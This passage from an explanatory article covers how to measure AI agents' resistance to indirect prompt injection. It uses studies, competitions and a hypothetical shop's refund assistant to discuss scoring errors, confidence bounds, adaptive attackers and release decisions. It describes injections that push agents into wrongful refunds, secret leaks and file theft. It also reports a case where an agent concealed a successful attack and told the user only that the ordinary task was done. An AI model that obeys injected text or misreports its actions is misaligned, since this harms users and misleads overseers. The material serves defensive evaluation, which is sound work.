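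Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds for attacks with a single exchange, because contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and that more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

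In October, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presented an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables.

### How test results mislead

A fixed list of attacks can make a model, like a defence, look safer than it is. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to design new attacks for that model. They tried these attacks on other office tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

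The list can also contain the wrong kind of attack. Most benchmarks use injections that give the agent a new task, such as emailing a file to a stranger. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which the attack instead alters a decision within the user's own task. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time, and a policy limiting the agent's tools reduced this only to 15.4%. The agent still used the expected tools, but with values the attacker had influenced. In the shop's case, a ticket could lead the model to treat an ordinary return as eligible for a damage refund.

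Some tests count attacks that never took place. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited one benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 injections never reached the agent. The test software still counted all 43 as attempts. It also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. When Shaw checked the values in 258 recorded runs, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

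The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.8% on the faulty test. On the corrected test, no attack succeeded, although the model read the injection in 41 of 43 cases. Shaw warns that he used a fixed set of attacks and that the result doesn't show that the model is safe. Rahman and Kim's reworded attacks succeeded against the same model.

The shop could easily make the same scoring mistake, because legitimate tickets and attacks both lead to refund calls. The test has to compare the order number, amount and destination with what the attacker wanted. Before a full run, the tester should confirm that the injection appears in the context and that the assistant can complete the ordinary task. The tester can then use the scripted calls to check whether the scoring rule counts a stranger's refund and ignores a legitimate one. Full traces make these faults much easier to find, and the shop can keep the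 traces safely because the test data is invented.

Using another model to judge whether an attack succeeded adds uncertainty. In *INFUSE* (2026), a model judged 19.6% of attack runs successful, while fixed rules counted 15.4% of the same runs as successful. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code to check results in AgentDojo partly because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as the judge. Code is enough to check whether an agent issued a refund, but judging whether a reply misleads a customer may require a person or a model. The Gray Swan competition used code to check most of the actions and a model to check what the user saw.

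The assistant's own answer is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, one of 43 attacks succeeded, and the agent told the user only that the ordinary task was complete.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. AutoDojo cites results in which CaMeL allowed no successful attacks on AgentDyn but completed none of the ordinary tasks. Shaw recorded a small coding model's security as unmeasurable because it couldn't produce a valid tool call in ten trivial tasks. Attacks can disrupt useful work even when they fail. In INFUSE, a model judged that only 8.4% of attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but Haiku's completion of ordinary tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

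An average success rate hides how much success varies between attackers' goals. CAISI's five example goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The average success rate was 57%, although some goals were much harder to achieve than others. The shop should therefore report wrongful refunds separately from rude replies.

### What a clean result can rule out

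Suppose that *n* independent attempts all fail. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. To find the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 attempts, the answer is 0.99%, or about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same result.

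An attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts give:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table applies both formulas to tests of different sizes.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Above 99.9% |
| 43 | 6.7% | 99.9% |
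| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

*Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM*, a 2026 University of Brasília study by da Silva, Messias and colleagues, asked agents to summarise a public tender with an injection in its attachment. Each agent could read a fake secret in a temporary folder but had no outside channel to send it through. A leak counted only if the exact secret appeared in the final answer. The researchers tried ten attack texts 30 times each on each of three models. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in 300 trials, while Haiku 4.5 leaked the secret in 42.0% and Sonnet 4.5 in 61.7%. The estimated upper limit on Opus 4.8's true leak rate under these conditions is 1.3%.

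That limit applies to these ten texts, three of which never worked on any of the models. Among the other seven, success rates against Haiku 4.5 ranged from 3% to 100%, so the choice of text mattered far more than the number of repeats. If each of the seven counts as a single attempt, up to 35% of similar new texts could plausibly work on Opus 4.8. This count is pessimistic, but 300 trials of ten texts are much weaker evidence than trials of 300 different texts. Opus 4.8 also wrote the attacks, and da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that it may have overlooked its own weaknesses.

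### Why adaptive attackers break the formula

Independent attempts all have the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures improves the odds over time. After one success, the attacker can reuse the same text, which will probably work more often than a new one.

In the Gray Swan competition, one style of attack worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. All the examples of it that Dziemian and colleagues grouped together came from one contestant. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of repeats. Testers get a better idea of how many weaknesses the attacks reveal if they group similar texts before counting.

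The formula can also overstate the risk. When CAISI tried the attack 25 times for each of its five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded for every goal. Some goals evidently stayed difficult however many times the testers repeated the attack.

Claude Opus 4.5's results show the same unevenness. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. The model was therefore very resistant in most scenarios and more vulnerable in a few, although part of the difference may reflect where contestants chose to spend their effort.

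A useful report gives the number of attempts allowed, what the attacker knew and how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. *AutoPI* (2026) reports success by scenario for different attempt budgets, which shows how much protection remains as the attacker keeps trying. An automated attacker makes such tests easier to run, but one trained against one developer's models may be less effective against another's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about comparing models because Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models.

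### Deciding whether to release the assistant

The shop should set its limits before it sees the results, while nobody has a reason to excuse a failure. Its release test might include 60 forbidden calls, 300 adaptive injection attempts and 200 ordinary tickets. These numbers are invented.

| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls sent to the policy check | 59 refused, but two simultaneous refunds for one order both went through | Blocks release |
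| Fake payment key in the broker | Absent from the context, runtime, replies and logs | Passes |
| 100 fake passwords typed into tickets | None reached another customer, but two remained in the logs | Does not block release |
| Refused destinations from every part | All connections failed, but the help-page search could look up any domain name | Blocks release |
| Adaptive injections with the real model | The model proposed six wrong refunds, and the software refused five | Does not block release |
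| Ordinary tickets | 188 handled correctly, compared with 191 without the protections | Passes, because the shop had set a minimum of 180 |

The shop should not release this version. An attacker who finds the double refund can reliably take money on order after order, and the open name lookups let data out of a program that reads strangers' reviews. Both failures are unacceptable even though the model usually resists injection, because the scripted tests check what happens when it doesn't.

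The two passwords in the logs are a weaker reason to delay. Few people can read the log text before the shop deletes it, so the shop can release the assistant while an engineer improves the filter. A payment key in the same log would block release, because the broker should have kept it out.

The wrongful refund that got through was for $40 on the attacker's own order. A customer could get the same refund by lying about a cracked kettle, so the injection added little to a risk the shop already accepts. The rate of losses across real tickets could differ from the one success in 300 test attempts, so the refund limits have to keep repeated losses affordable. If the refund had been on a stranger's order, even one success would block release, because the policy check should make such refunds impossible.

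After fixing the two faults, the shop should repeat all the scripted tests, since a repair to one check can break another.

### Changes that require a new test

The scripted tests don't need a model and take little time, so the shop can run them automatically whenever someone changes the code, a permission, a policy or the allowlist. The shop should also run canary tests after any change to the logging software or the route to the model provider.

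Tests with the real model cost more, because each attempt runs the whole assistant. They are necessary after a change to any of these:

- the model or its version
- the system prompt or a tool description
- the set of tools
- the sources of text that the assistant reads.

A newer model isn't safer in every case, as Anthropic acknowledged about Claude Opus 5.5. The shop should also rerun the ordinary tickets, since a model that resists more attacks may refuse honest customers more often.

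Some changes happen outside the shop, since a supplier can alter a remote tool and a model provider may update a model without changing its name. Running the tests monthly would catch many of these changes, though up to a month late. The shop should also add a test case for each real attack it discovers, with several rewordings of the attack and invented values in place of the customer's data.
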